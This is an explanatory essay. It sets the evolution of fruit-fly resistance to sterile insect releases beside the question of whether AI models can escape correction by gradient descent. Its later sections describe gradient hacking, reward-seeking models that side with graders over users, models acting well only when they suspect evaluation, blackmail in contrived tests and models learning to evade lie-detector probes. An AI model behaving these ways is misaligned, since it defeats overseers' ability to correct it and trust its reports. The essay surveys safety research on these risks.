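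Population declines show the same pattern. Releases at sterile-to-wild ratios of 50:1 to 100:1 reduced Japan's melon flies by more than 99%. Medflies fell by 50–93% in Nicaragua at ratios of 700:1 to 3,160:1, and by about 80% in Hawaii at 100:1 to 400:1. The Hawaiian programme did as well as many of the Nicaraguan ones with far fewer sterile flies per wild fly, so factors other than species and ratio must matter a good deal.

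The evidence fits the proposal, but it compares only one species with complex courtship and two related species with simple courtship. Any other difference between medflies and the other two could produce the same pattern. If courtship is the reason, mating avoidance should also be harder for melon flies to evolve, because females have fewer differences to notice in a simpler display. Shelly and McInnis describe melon fly courtship as very simple, which makes the report from Okinawa somewhat more surprising than the one from Kauai.

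### Telling the two causes apart

As with the search for new males on Kauai, better results from fresh stock would not alone prove that the old strain had deteriorated. To test this, researchers need to offer males from both stocks to females from the release area and to females whose ancestors never met a sterile male.

The table shows what they might find, using numbers invented for illustration. Each number is how many matings a sterile male would get for each one a wild male gets, assuming that each problem halves the sterile male's success.

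| Cause | Old stock, unexposed females | Old stock, exposed females | Fresh stock, unexposed females | Fresh stock, exposed females |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strain deterioration | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to a trait acquired in the factory | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resistance to a trait that fresh stock shares | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deterioration and resistance to a factory trait | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

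In tests with only exposed females, old males do badly and fresh males do well in both of the first two rows. Testing unexposed females distinguishes the two cases, because these females accept the old males only if those males have not deteriorated. A trait that fresh stock shares with the old stock might be an effect of radiation, or a regional difference if the new colony came from elsewhere.

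The reciprocal cross, which pairs factory females with wild males from the release area, can help rule out poor health or mismatched mating times, as it did on Kauai. It cannot show whether the wild females or the factory males have changed, because factory females would mate normally with wild males in either case.

Each fruit fly study fills only some of the table's four columns. The comparison of Okinawa with Ishigaki and the cage tests on Kauai tested old stock on exposed and unexposed females. Shelly compared old stock with partly fresh stock but did not compare exposed with unexposed females. Matsuyama and Kuba tested only old stock on females from outside the programme.

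Such a test must be done while the replacement strain is still new, because its advantage can fade. Koyama's new strain resembled the old one after 15 generations, and Shelly's line 1 had lost its advantage by the tenth. Researchers who waited that long might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the females had become resistant. The cage must also be large enough, since factory males looked better than wild ones in Koyama's small cages.

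Frozen stock could help with both problems. If a programme froze embryos from its colony at the start, it could later offer males from that stock to each new generation of wild females. If those males became less successful, that would suggest the females had changed, provided that freezing did not harm the males and researchers kept the test conditions the same. Panama's programme has already used a frozen screwworm strain for production, so the method is practical for at least one species.

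### How deterioration gives females something to avoid

Strain deterioration can also make behavioural resistance possible, because females can evolve to avoid sterile males only if they can tell them from wild ones. Hasty wing vibration, shorter courtship or an unusual mating time could each let them do so.

Deterioration of the released males lets females distinguish them from wild males, but it also weakens selection for avoiding them because they win fewer matings. A female who avoids sterile males completely leaves 1 + cS/M times as many offspring as one with no preference, where c is the sterile males' competitiveness and S/M is the number of sterile males per wild male. At nine sterile males per wild male, she leaves ten times as many if competitiveness is 1, but only 2.8 times as many if it is 0.2. Resistance should therefore evolve fastest when sterile males are different enough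 to recognise but still competitive enough to win many matings.

Shelly's lines suggest that a recognisable difference could return within ten generations of a programme bringing in fresh stock, although not necessarily in the same form. The two lines came from the same kind of cross and lived under the same conditions, but they declined by different amounts. If separate colonies also change in different ways, a preference that protects females from one factory strain may be less useful against the next, and a programme that rotates its strains would be harder to evade.

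## Whether avoidance can spread before the population collapses

Avoiding sterile males helps a female only while there are wild males to mate with. If a programme wipes out the rest of the population quickly enough, the females that avoid sterile males disappear too, no matter how many more offspring they left than other females. Bull and Gomulkiewicz built their model to find out when avoidance can spread fast enough to prevent this.

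### A few avoiding females in a shrinking population

The model uses the earlier formula for a female's preference for wild males, π, with sterile males as competitive as wild ones:

P = πM / (πM + S).

Each female leaves bP surviving daughters, so females with this preference can increase only if the number of wild males satisfies

M > S / (π(b − 1)).

If every female has preference π, shrinking the population therefore takes π times as many sterile males as it would if females had no preference.

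In Bull and Gomulkiewicz's main example, there are 330,000 wild females and 330,000 wild males, the programme keeps 3 million sterile males in the field, and b is 10. Most females have no preference, but a few have a π of 4. A female with no preference leaves 0.99 daughters, so the numbers of such females slowly decline, while an avoiding female leaves 3.06. By the same formula, avoiding females start to decline too once there are fewer than about 83,000 wild males.

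Whether the population survives depends on how common females that avoid sterile males are at the start. If they make up 0.91% of females, they multiply for a while, but the number of wild males falls too far and the population dies out. If they make up 3.03%, they multiply fast enough to halt the decline, and the population recovers. Raising the number of sterile males by 5%, to 3.15 million, prevents this recovery.

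These percentages are specific to this example, because it starts almost exactly at the point where the releases begin to work. Ordinary females would replace themselves if there were 333,333 wild males, and the example starts with 330,000. The result therefore depends on details such as the model's allowance for crowding and its small background death rate. A simpler version in the model's appendix, *Formal equations for resistance evolution under the sterile insect technique*, omits both. By its equations, 0.91% would be enough to save the population from 3 million sterile males.

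With 4 million sterile males, the simpler version also ends in extinction. The table below, calculated from the appendix's equations, compares that case with a programme that starts with the same number but uses proportional release. Avoidance depends on a single gene, and each fly carries one copy of it. When an avoiding female mates with a male that lacks the avoidance version, half of her daughters inherit it.

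| Generation | Avoiding females, constant release | All females, constant release | Share avoiding, constant release | Avoiding females, proportional release | All females, proportional release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 330,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 | 330,000 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 257,000 | 1.9% | 4,900 | 257,000 |
| 3 | 6,500 | 162,000 | 4.0% | 8,000 | 204,000 |
| 4 | 6,000 | 69,000 | 8.6% | 13,300 | 169,000 |
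| 5 | 2,600 | 14,700 | 17% | 22,400 | 152,000 |
| 6 | 260 | 820 | 31% | 39,100 | 154,000 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | – | 72,000 | 185,000 |

Under constant release, selection favours avoidance in every generation, and its share rises from 0.9% to 31%. But the number of avoiding females peaks in the third generation, and by the seventh hardly any flies are left. The ratio of sterile to wild males rises so steeply that it soon helps these females little to be four times as ready to accept a wild male.

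Inheritance also limits the number of avoiding females. In the third generation each still leaves about 1.4 daughters, but nearly all their mates lack the gene, so about half of those daughters lack it too. Males that carry the gene pass it to some daughters of ordinary females, but those females have too few daughters to make up the loss. As a result, there are fewer avoiding females in the fourth generation than in the third.

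Evolutionary rescue occurs when a population adapts in time to escape extinction. Usually the individuals with the right genes survive, and the fate of the others matters little. Here, however, females that avoid sterile males also depend on families without this trait, which supply most of their mates.

### Cutting the releases or stopping them early

Under proportional release, the ratio stays at about 12 sterile males per wild male. An avoiding female therefore leaves 2.5 daughters in every generation, however small the population becomes. By the fifth generation the programme is releasing only 1.8 million males, and soon afterwards the population starts to grow again.

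Bull and Gomulkiewicz find the same difference in their full model. With 0.91% avoiding females and 3 million sterile males at the start, constant release eliminates the population, but under proportional release the population never falls below 100,000. When proportional release starts with 11.75 million sterile males, the population shrinks rapidly at first, but avoiding females survive because each can still leave 1.01 daughters.

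In this example, a fixed ratio would have to exceed 36:1 to eliminate the avoidant females too, compared with 9:1 for ordinary females. Managers who did not know that a few females had a π of 4 would have no reason to choose the higher ratio, and the early results would look good under either.

Stopping releases too soon also risks making a later campaign fail. If the constant-release programme in the table ended in the sixth generation, about 820 females would remain, and almost a third of them would avoid sterile males, up from fewer than one in a hundred. The model assumes that avoidance does not reduce a female's fitness, so this share would persist as the population recovered. If the population grew back to 330,000 females and the programme again released 4 million males, the average female would leave 1.3 daughters and the second campaign would fail.

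Bull and Gomulkiewicz simulate a programme that repeatedly stops releases when 10 females remain and resumes them when there are more than 1,000. Avoidance increases over the cycles until most females avoid sterile males. Even then, continuous releases could still eliminate the population, because 1,000 is far below the threshold at which avoiding females can maintain their numbers despite the releases. Managers who let the population grow much larger before resuming would have less margin below that threshold.

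### Flies arriving from elsewhere

Migration keeps a population going under constant selection for avoidance, but it also dilutes the gene for avoidance because most migrants don't carry it. Bull and Gomulkiewicz simulate an island that receives flies from an untreated mainland where 0.91% carry the gene, this time with a π of 2. With about 1,030 migrants per generation, the releases suppress the island's population, and the gene settles at 3.2% among the few flies present.

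With about 3,500 migrants per generation, the population does not collapse, even though the avoidance gene reaches a frequency of only 4.3%. If no females avoided sterile males, the releases would suppress the population despite this migration. The migrants also help the avoiding females by supplying wild males.

A pest population that persists under heavy releases may therefore contain few resistant females, or none if enough flies keep arriving. Bull and Gomulkiewicz tried only a few migration rates and warn that other arrangements could give different results. In their model, flies migrate only from the mainland to the treated island, so they cannot carry avoidance back.

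### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that preference is a matter of degree. A female who never accepted a sterile male would leave b daughters whatever the release ratio, provided she found a wild male, so constant release could not overwhelm such females as it does those in the table. Bull and Gomulkiewicz argue that preferences within a species are usually graded, and they see no obvious way for an absolute preference to evolve before releases begin.

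The model also assumes that every female mates. When wild males are very rare, a choosy female might die before she meets one, which would help the programme. *Fruit fly control with the Sterile Insect Technique* presents a more recent model that also leaves out this difficulty, and describes the omission as a worst case for pest managers. That model gives the critical constant release rate for eradication, but its mating preferences are fixed and cannot evolve.

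Females can also recover some of their lost fertility by remating, which Bull and Gomulkiewicz do not model. Sutter and colleagues cite fruit flies that evolved within ten generations to mate more often when some of the males carried a gene that distorts the sex ratio of their offspring and reduces their fertility. Evolution that fast could matter in a release programme.

Most behaviour has more complex genetics than a single gene with a large effect. If many genes influence avoidance, the population could shift gradually towards stronger preferences instead of relying on one rare gene. How this would change the outcome depends on how much females' preferences vary before the releases start.

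The main model assumes the population is thoroughly mixed. It has no districts where wild flies are dense and sterile males are scarce, so avoidance cannot build up there while the population collapses elsewhere.

### Resistance to an inherited lethal gene

Alphey, Bonsall and Alphey (2011), in *Modeling resistance to genetic control of insects*, studied a different kind of resistance. In their model, released males carry an engineered gene that kills their offspring, and some wild insects carry a hypothetical gene that protects against it. The released males lack the protective gene, so their surviving offspring also inherit a non-protective version from them. Alphey and colleagues found that this dilution could limit or prevent the spread of resistance. Radiation-sterilised males leave no surviving offspring, so they cannot dilute genes for mating avoidance in this way.

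Watkinson-Powell and Alphey (2017), in *Resistance to genetic insect control*, give a numerical example in which dilution is not enough. The protective gene starts at a frequency of one in a thousand and does not reduce fitness. One copy saves 80% of the offspring that inherit a lethal gene from their father, and two copies save 90%. Each generation, the programme releases 20 males for every wild male.

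The population falls to 1.1% of its original size in three generations, which would look like success. But by the thirteenth generation about half of all copies of the gene are protective, and by the twenty-fifth the population has recovered to 46% of its original size. Without the protective version, the population would have disappeared in ten generations.

This model uses proportional release, which may make resistance look more dangerous than it would be under constant release. But physiological protection, unlike graded avoidance, works even when a female mates with a released male. It therefore becomes more useful as wild males become scarce and a preference for them loses its value.

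Releasing enough additional males therefore defeats graded avoidance. But if a single copy of a gene gives complete protection without reducing fitness, a higher release ratio makes the gene spread faster. This is the worst case that Alphey, Bonsall and Alphey (2010) consider in *Modelling resistance to genetic control of insects*. They expect such strong resistance to show up quickly in trial results, giving managers time to switch to another strain.

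Watkinson-Powell and Alphey then add a neighbouring untreated population, with 1%, 5% or 10% of mated females moving each way per generation. If resistance doesn't reduce fitness, it becomes more common in the untreated population than in the treated one, because the lethal gene spreads there but fewer gene copies without resistance do. Migrants from the untreated population then bring resistance into the treated one. If resistance slightly reduces fitness, these migrants are mostly susceptible. The second outcome seems more likely for avoidance of radiation-sterilised males, because no lethal gene can spread to the untreated population and favour resistance there.

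Speed also matters in newer work on gene drives, engineered genes that more than half of a carrier's offspring inherit. *Mate choice against gene drives leads to evolutionary rescue* simulates a harmful drive in a population whose females can recognise male carriers. Females sometimes evolve to reject these males, which can eliminate the drive and save the population. Rejection has the most effect when the drive spreads slowly, because the preference has time to evolve.

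Such models still lack basic measurements. In *Anticipating evolutionary responses of mosquito mating systems to population suppression* (2025), Cator and Bonsall propose a mathematical framework for adding mating behaviour to models of mosquito releases. They point out that researchers know little about how that behaviour varies within and between wild populations.

### Hot spots and staged releases on Okinawa

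Bull and Gomulkiewicz did not fit their model to Okinawa or Kauai, so applying it to either island is inference. On Okinawa, most of what the managers did should have worked against avoidance. They reduced the wild population before releasing any sterile flies, and they continued the releases as wild flies became rare and even when the traps were empty.

But the population in the table collapses within seven generations, while traps on Okinawa kept catching wild flies for about three years, or roughly 21 generations, after the main releases began. Part of the delay came from treating the south before the north, and the hot spots probably account for much of the rest.

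In a hot spot, constant release behaves like proportional release. The programme releases the same number of males each week and the wild population does not shrink, so the ratio of sterile to wild males stays the same. Year-round fruit makes this worse by increasing both b and M, and an increase in either reduces the preference females need to replace themselves.

The following estimate for a hot spot uses figures given earlier where possible. The competitiveness of sterile males is 0.2, the Secretariat's field estimate for an ageing factory strain. The value of b is 5, which matches Shelly and McInnis's calculation that 80% egg sterility would balance births and deaths. The other two figures are assumptions: 10 sterile males per wild male, and 1% of females avoiding sterile males at the start.

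Two thirds of ordinary females' matings would then be sterile, but each ordinary female would still leave 1.7 daughters, so the population would persist. If avoidance were inherited as shown in the table, it would spread as follows over the 11 to 17 generations that probably passed before Hibino and Iwahashi finished their tests.

| Avoiding females' preference | Share after 11 generations | Share after 17 generations |
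|---|---|---|
| π = 2 | 10% | 29% |
| π = 4 | 42% | 83% |

A strong preference that about 1% of females already had could therefore have become common in time for the tests. A weaker preference would probably have been hard to detect. For the tests to detect avoidance, the females would also have had to come from hot spots or from places that flies from hot spots had reached.

The same figures may explain why the eradication could succeed anyway. Even if every female in the hot spot had a π of 4, the population would shrink once the ratio passed 80:1. The programme could achieve this, since Kume and Miyako ended with trap ratios above 100:1.

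Staging the releases from south to north could have helped or hindered avoidance. Until crews reached the north, flies from there could move south and dilute any avoidance that had evolved. Avoiding females could also move north before the sterile males arrived there. Treating one area at a time let managers release more males per hectare than spreading the same flies over the whole island would have, which should have shortened the time available for selection.

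### Kauai and a Chinese island

The wild population in the old release area on Kauai was probably never close to collapse. If medflies also need about 80% egg sterility to stop growing, the 10–30% measured there left each female with at least 3.5 surviving daughters, before any losses to crowding. At the competitiveness implied by the 1993 results, the programme would have needed more than 900 sterile males per wild male, instead of about 100. The trials were meant to compare strains, so the researchers did not need to keep increasing the releases until the population died out.

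Years of incomplete suppression gave avoidance time to spread, though selection for it was weak once few eggs were sterile. The risk is probably greatest at intermediate levels of sterility. If 60% of ordinary females' matings are sterile and b is 5, the population can still double each generation until crowding stops it, while a female with a π of 4 leaves 1.8 times as many daughters as an ordinary one. The old release area may have passed through this intermediate stage before 1992.

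Crowding could have slowed this evolution. In Bull and Gomulkiewicz's model, differences between ordinary and avoiding females almost vanish as the population nears the largest size its habitat can support. They note that another way of modelling crowding might not have this effect. If crowding kills larvae at the same rate whichever kind of mother they had, avoiding females keep their full relative advantage.

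Mosquito releases on Shazai Island in Guangzhou, China, show that incomplete suppression does not always lead to detectable avoidance. In *Ecological dynamics of field Aedes albopictus populations under Wolbachia-mediated suppression*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2025) tested females there after three years of releases of males carrying the sterilising bacterium *Wolbachia*. In the second and third years, release ratios averaged about 12:1 and 16:1, and adult numbers stayed roughly 90% below those on an untreated island.

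Li and colleagues collected young mosquitoes from both islands, raised their offspring under the same conditions and let the females choose between wild and released males. In tests with 747 females, those from Shazai were no less willing than the others to mate with released males, and they chose released males more often than the others did when the two kinds of male were equally common. They also mated as quickly with released males as with wild ones, though this comparison had only ten trials per group.

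However, the cages were only 30 centimetres across, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that factory males may do unusually well in them, so avoidance that matters outdoors could have gone unnoticed.

If avoidance did not evolve on Shazai, migration may explain why. After releases ended on another island in the project, mosquitoes recovered fastest in the zones nearest untreated land and around a shop that drew visitors, which suggests mosquitoes were arriving from elsewhere. If Shazai received similar numbers of migrants, its females may have had few ancestors that lived through the releases. The population may also have lacked inherited differences in mate choice, or needed more time to evolve avoidance.

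Both reported field cases of avoidance come from populations that survived several years of releases, but the Shazai population also survived that long. Sutter and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on how competitive the released males are, how much females' mating behaviour already varies genetically, and how fast the population disappears. They recommend measuring that genetic variation as well as the average response.

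Measuring how common avoiding females are would take a large test. In Bull and Gomulkiewicz's example, the population goes extinct if they make up 0.91% of it and recovers if they make up 3.03%. A sample of 300 females would contain about three avoiding females in the first case and nine in the second. A single mating could not identify them, because avoiding females sometimes accept sterile males and ordinary females often mate with wild ones. Researchers would have to test several daughters of each female to find families that consistently favoured wild males.

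## Whether a model can escape correction by gradient descent

Wild females could evade the melon fly programme because it worked only through mating, which they could refuse. Some AI researchers argue that a neural network cannot refuse correction in this way. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, to improve its score. If an unwanted trait lowers the score, training changes the parameters that produce the trait.

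### The argument that traits have nowhere to hide

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that if an AI is secretly planning to kill someone, "gradient descent will notice this and make it less likely" in future. A critical reply, *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, quotes this claim. The word "notice" is figurative. They argued that a secret plot needs neural circuitry, which training can take apart and reuse for something that improves the score.

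The essay also called AI systems "white boxes", which some readers took to mean that researchers understand what happens inside them. Pope replied in the discussion *quick takes on ai is easy to control* that the phrase referred to optimisation. A training method that can calculate how each parameter affects the score gives more control than one that relies only on the system's behaviour, even if nobody understands what the parameters do.

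*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, from the AI company Conjecture, gives a more technical version. Gradient hacking is a hypothetical in which a network manipulates its own training to preserve a trait. Conjecture points out that gradient descent adjusts every parameter that contributes to a bad output, in proportion to its effect on the score. Any circuitry that shielded the trait would also affect the score, so training would change it too. Conjecture adds that counterexamples are easy to construct where these conditions do not hold.

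In his reply to the essay, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes objected that a person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and the brain does not necessarily overwrite it. This doesn't refute the argument, since brains may learn quite differently from neural networks, but it raises the question of what happens to a trait that has no effect on behaviour during training.

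To correct a trait, gradient descent therefore needs more than access to the model's parameters. The trait must also affect outputs that are scored in training, and those outputs must receive lower scores. The correction lasts only if it carries over to situations outside training.

The most secure part of the argument is that gradient descent has access to all of a model's parameters, although training often changes less than it could. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR* summarises research in which reinforcement learning left about 80% of a model's parameters unchanged, compared with about 20% for supervised training. Developers also sometimes freeze most of a network to save computing. A network can therefore improve at a task while most of it stays the same, but this does not show that a trait can resist correction, because gradient descent could still alter the unchanged parameters if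 they affected the score.

### A two-action example

Suppose a network chooses between a wanted action and an unwanted one. It calculates a number, z, that measures how strongly it favours the wanted action, and takes that action with probability

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In supervised training, the trainer supplies the wanted action as the correct answer, and gradient descent raises log q. The push on z is the slope of log q with respect to z, which is 1 − q, so it is stronger when the network is less likely to take the wanted action.

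In reinforcement learning, the network produces an action and the trainer scores it. If the wanted action scores 1 and the unwanted one 0, the average reward is q, and its gradient with respect to z is q(1 − q). The extra factor of q appears because the network must produce the wanted action before that action can be rewarded.

The table compares the two methods. One unit of training is the amount that would raise z by 1 if the push stayed at 1.

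| Starting q | Supervised push | Reinforcement push | Supervised training needed to reach q = 0.5 | Reinforcement learning needed to reach q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 3.1 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 5.6 | 108 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 15 | 1,000,000 |

These are averages, and in any one run the network may never try a rare action. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on 1,600 questions per run, sampling eight answers to each. An action whose probability stayed at 0.0001 in any one answer would have a 28% chance of never appearing in a run of that size. Some methods magnify the reward for a rare success, but only after one has occurred.

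Real models can produce an enormous number of possible outputs. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a similar rule for that case, in which an output's probability changes in proportion to its current value. The rule resembles the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread through a population. The rule also includes a term for how training on one output affects another, so an output that never appears can still become more or less likely if it relies on the same parameters as outputs that do.

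In supervised training, the network cannot avoid the encounter through which the treatment works, because the trainer supplies the answer and gradient descent raises that answer's probability, however unlikely the network was to produce it. In reinforcement learning, the encounter happens only if the network produces the relevant output, so a behaviour that never appears receives no direct correction.

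Supervised training loses this advantage when the aim is to remove a rare unwanted action. If the network already takes the wanted action 99.99% of the time, 1 − q is 0.0001 and q(1 − q) is almost the same, so either method would barely affect the remaining 0.01%. Trainers could instead give the network an example of the unwanted action and train it to make that action less likely. The push is then q, which is close to 1, but the trainers have to know what the unwanted action is and in what situation it would occur.

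### Behaviour that training never elicits

The probability q describes one situation, and a network may behave differently in another. Suppose that z equals a + b in a situation that training includes, but only a in one that it leaves out. The parameters a and b both start at zero, so at first the network takes the unwanted action half the time in either situation.

Training raises a and b equally, because they have equal effects on z. When z has risen by 6 in the trained situation, the network takes the unwanted action only 0.25% of the time. But a has risen by only 3, so in the other situation the network still takes the unwanted action 4.7% of the time.

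More of the same training would eventually reduce that figure to 0.25% too, but it would take about 400 times as much training as the first stage. The network now almost never takes the unwanted action where training can score it, so further training changes it very little. The correction would carry over completely if behaviour in both situations depended only on a, and not at all if behaviour in the untrained situation did not depend on a.

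Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, analyse a related problem, in which a trainer can train an agent in only some situations and the agent's preferences shift in response. They find that the trainer generally does best to over-correct, training the agent to go beyond the ideal action so that its preferences move further in the right direction in untrained situations. The trainer should also choose training situations partly for how well their effects will carry over to other situations. But this benefit disappears if the agent's preferences could take any form, because its behaviour in trained situations then gives no assurance about its behaviour in others.

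There is encouraging evidence that good behaviour can carry over beyond the situations used in training. In a 2026 study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. The training improved results on over 80% of more than 50 independent benchmarks. According to OpenAI's summary, each situation tested a trait under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives, and a small amount of this data was enough.

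This supports Belrose and Pope, since it suggests that much of a model's good behaviour depends on shared parameters like *a*. However, a benchmark can detect only behaviour that its questions elicit, so the study is weaker evidence about traits that appear in neither training nor testing. OpenAI has also observed models reasoning about whether they are in training or under evaluation, so a model might behave well in both for strategic reasons.

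Some situations are too dangerous to include in training. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) considers one in which an AI has a real option to take control from people, and developers rely on it to refuse. Developers cannot directly check that it would refuse without giving it the option, and if it accepts, they may be unable to correct it. They can build imitations of the situation, but then they rely on the model to behave the same way in both.

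### When the score favours the wrong trait

The argument also assumes that unwanted traits lower the score. Soubki and colleagues studied traits that the score does not target, which can rise or fall because they happen to accompany rewarded outputs. They call this trait hitchhiking. If T is the average level of a trait, its change in one training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

Here s measures how strongly an output shows the trait, and ω is the output's probability after the step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely. The final term accounts for changes in the same output's score on the trait, and is zero if the trait is visible in the output itself. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations.

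In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, a trait that never earned reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If no action displayed the trait, it could not change.

Soubki and colleagues then trained language models on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a user's hint about the answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The training had unintentionally strengthened this unwanted trait, probably because copying a hint that is right half the time earns twice as much reward as guessing among four options.

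A more general version of this problem is reward-seeking, in which a model acts on what it believes its grader rewards, even when its user or developer wants something else. The grader may be another model or an automatic test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered 4 when it was given a request for a random odd number alongside a stray block of data suggesting that the grader rewarded even ones.

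To measure reward-seeking, researchers mostly from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders rewarded a certain style of code while users or developers preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. Comparing the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. If the documents had merely made one style more familiar, the model should not consistently favour the grader's preferred style.

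Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, but the balance between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. In two further tests, the late version's honesty depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completing the task.

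The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained one of these models to exploit flaws in its scoring. That model showed a gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. The o3 result comes from a single training run, so the trend may be weaker or stronger in other models.

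A wild female avoids the sterile male, whereas a reward-seeking model goes through training and produces outputs that the grader scores highly. Wherever the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can behave identically, so training has no basis for favouring either. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may therefore change only the model's beliefs about what earns reward.

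In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues (2026) propose Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with total compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. They also tested the framework on real reinforcement-learning runs. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very low starting probability if training is varied enough.

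The two-action example helps to explain why. Suppose each environment has its own trick for earning reward, which the model initially uses 1% of the time, and the model tries reward-seeking only 0.01% of the time. Both work equally well. If training is split equally among N environments, each trick is reinforced in only 1/N of the training, while reward-seeking is reinforced in all of it. The average push is about 0.01/N on each trick and 0.0001 on reward-seeking, so reward-seeking grows faster once there are more than 100 environments. This assumes that reward-seeking learned in one environment carries over fully to the others.

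Strategies that the model rarely tries are therefore harder to learn, whether they are good or bad, but a strategy that is useful everywhere can still be learned. What the model tries early in training matters a lot. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes how behaviours that begin with an advantage tend to extend it, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that the reward function only evaluates what the model explores. Developers can influence both the initial advantages and the exploration by training the model on good examples before reinforcement learning.

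### How training differs from natural selection

Avoidance could spread among wild flies because females that refused sterile males left more daughters. A network under training is a single model with no breeding population. The Price equation still applies to it because the probabilities of its possible outputs must add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Escaping correction does not strengthen a trait that training never elicits. The trait stays as it is unless training on other things happens to strengthen or weaken it.

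A hidden trait in a model also doesn't depend on the rest of a population. Females that avoided sterile males still needed wild males to mate with, so enough sterile males could eliminate them along with the other flies. More training in the same situations puts no comparable pressure on a trait that appears only in other situations. It may weaken the trait if the trait shares parameters with the trained behaviour, as in the example with a and b, but this effect shrinks as the trained behaviour improves.

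Avoidance in the flies depended on inherited variation, whereas gradient descent doesn't need a useful mutation to arise by chance, because it calculates which way to move each parameter. This makes correction far more efficient than natural selection when the trainer can supply the right answer. Reinforcement learning is closer to the fly case because it calculates the direction from outputs the network happened to sample, which act as the variation.

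Directed updates can also produce something like avoidance. If a model behaves badly in a situation that is scored during training, gradient descent can raise the score by removing the tendency altogether or by suppressing it only in situations of that kind. Both changes improve the score equally, and in the example with a and b, training did some of each. Flies would have needed an inherited ability to recognise sterile males before selection could favour refusing them, but a model can learn the equivalent distinction during training by gradient descent.

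The trainers' greatest advantage is that they choose the data. They can repeat any situation they can construct, write the correct response themselves and test copies of the model before anyone uses it, whereas managers on Okinawa could not bring a sterile male to every wild female. If trainers find a situation in which the model misbehaves, they can add it to the training data.

However, choosing the data does not guarantee control over what the model learns from it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) examined unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised training. These included confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a highly contrived test. Removing training examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait.

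Much of the date confusion and blackmail came from the "teacher" model that had written the example answers. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed both traits, but dropping the same prompts from the training did not. The teacher's influence was evidently spread across many examples that looked harmless. Supervised training had changed the model's parameters as intended, but had also passed on traits that the trainers could not see in the data. Researchers have tried to find traits that outputs do not reveal by examining a model's internal activity, for instance with a lie detector whose result becomes part of the training score.

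## Training language models with a lie detector

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, the model's activations. A lie detector is a small classifier that reads some of them. To build one, researchers record the activations for answers they know to be truthful or deceptive, then fit weights that separate the two groups. If h is the list of activations at one point, the simplest kind of detector calculates

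p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h − k)),

where w·h is the weighted sum of the activations and k is a constant. It flags the answer as deceptive if p exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more lies but also flags more truthful answers.

Anyone who judges answers by their text alone may reward a convincing lie as highly as the truth. But a model that knowingly lies presumably still represents the truth in its activations, and wording the lie better need not remove that representation. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can often read a concept from a model's activations even when the model cannot describe it accurately.

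Researchers have made only modest claims for training on such signals, and nobody appears to have claimed that it prevents all evasion. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggests that superficial compliance "could be harder" when training targets activations instead of answers. Prasad and colleagues found that their model learned the wanted behaviour more easily than it learned to evade the detector, but thought that more training might change this.

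Some writers on AI safety expect training against a lie detector to backfire. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes warnings by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz that such training also favours thoughts that are harder to detect, and agrees with them about straightforward versions of the method. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares the process to natural selection: training removes the bad behaviours that the detector catches, further training produces new ones, and over many rounds bad behaviour evolves to escape detection.

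### Cundy and Gleave's experiment

Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this concern in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a dataset they built called DolusChat. Each of its roughly 65,000 examples contains background information, a user's question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app's records show that it recommended unsuitable content to children. The company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive answer is that nothing has.

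They counted an answer as deceptive if it contradicted information earlier in the conversation. *Telling FIBS* (2026) instead targets statements that the model itself believes are false. Contradictions are easier to check than beliefs, but some may be honest mistakes.

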